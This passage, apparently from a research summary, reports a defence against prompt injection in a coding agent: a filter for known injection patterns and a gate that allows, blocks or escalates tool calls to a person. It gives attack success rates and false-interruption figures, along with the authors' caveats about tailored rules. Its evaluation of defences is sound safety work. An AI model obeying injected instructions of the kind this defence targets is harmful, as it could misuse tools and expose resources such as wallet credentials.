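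Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for known injection patterns and a gate that allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of harmless tasks, the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls.

Zhao and colleagues say that finding no successes in 169 attacks isn't evidence of general protection. They wrote seven of the gate's rules specifically for the sensitive resources in the test, such as the wallet's credentials, and they counted a call sent for human review as a stopped attack. Even if the attacks were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 1.8%, and it would apply only to attacks like the ones they designed the rules to stop.
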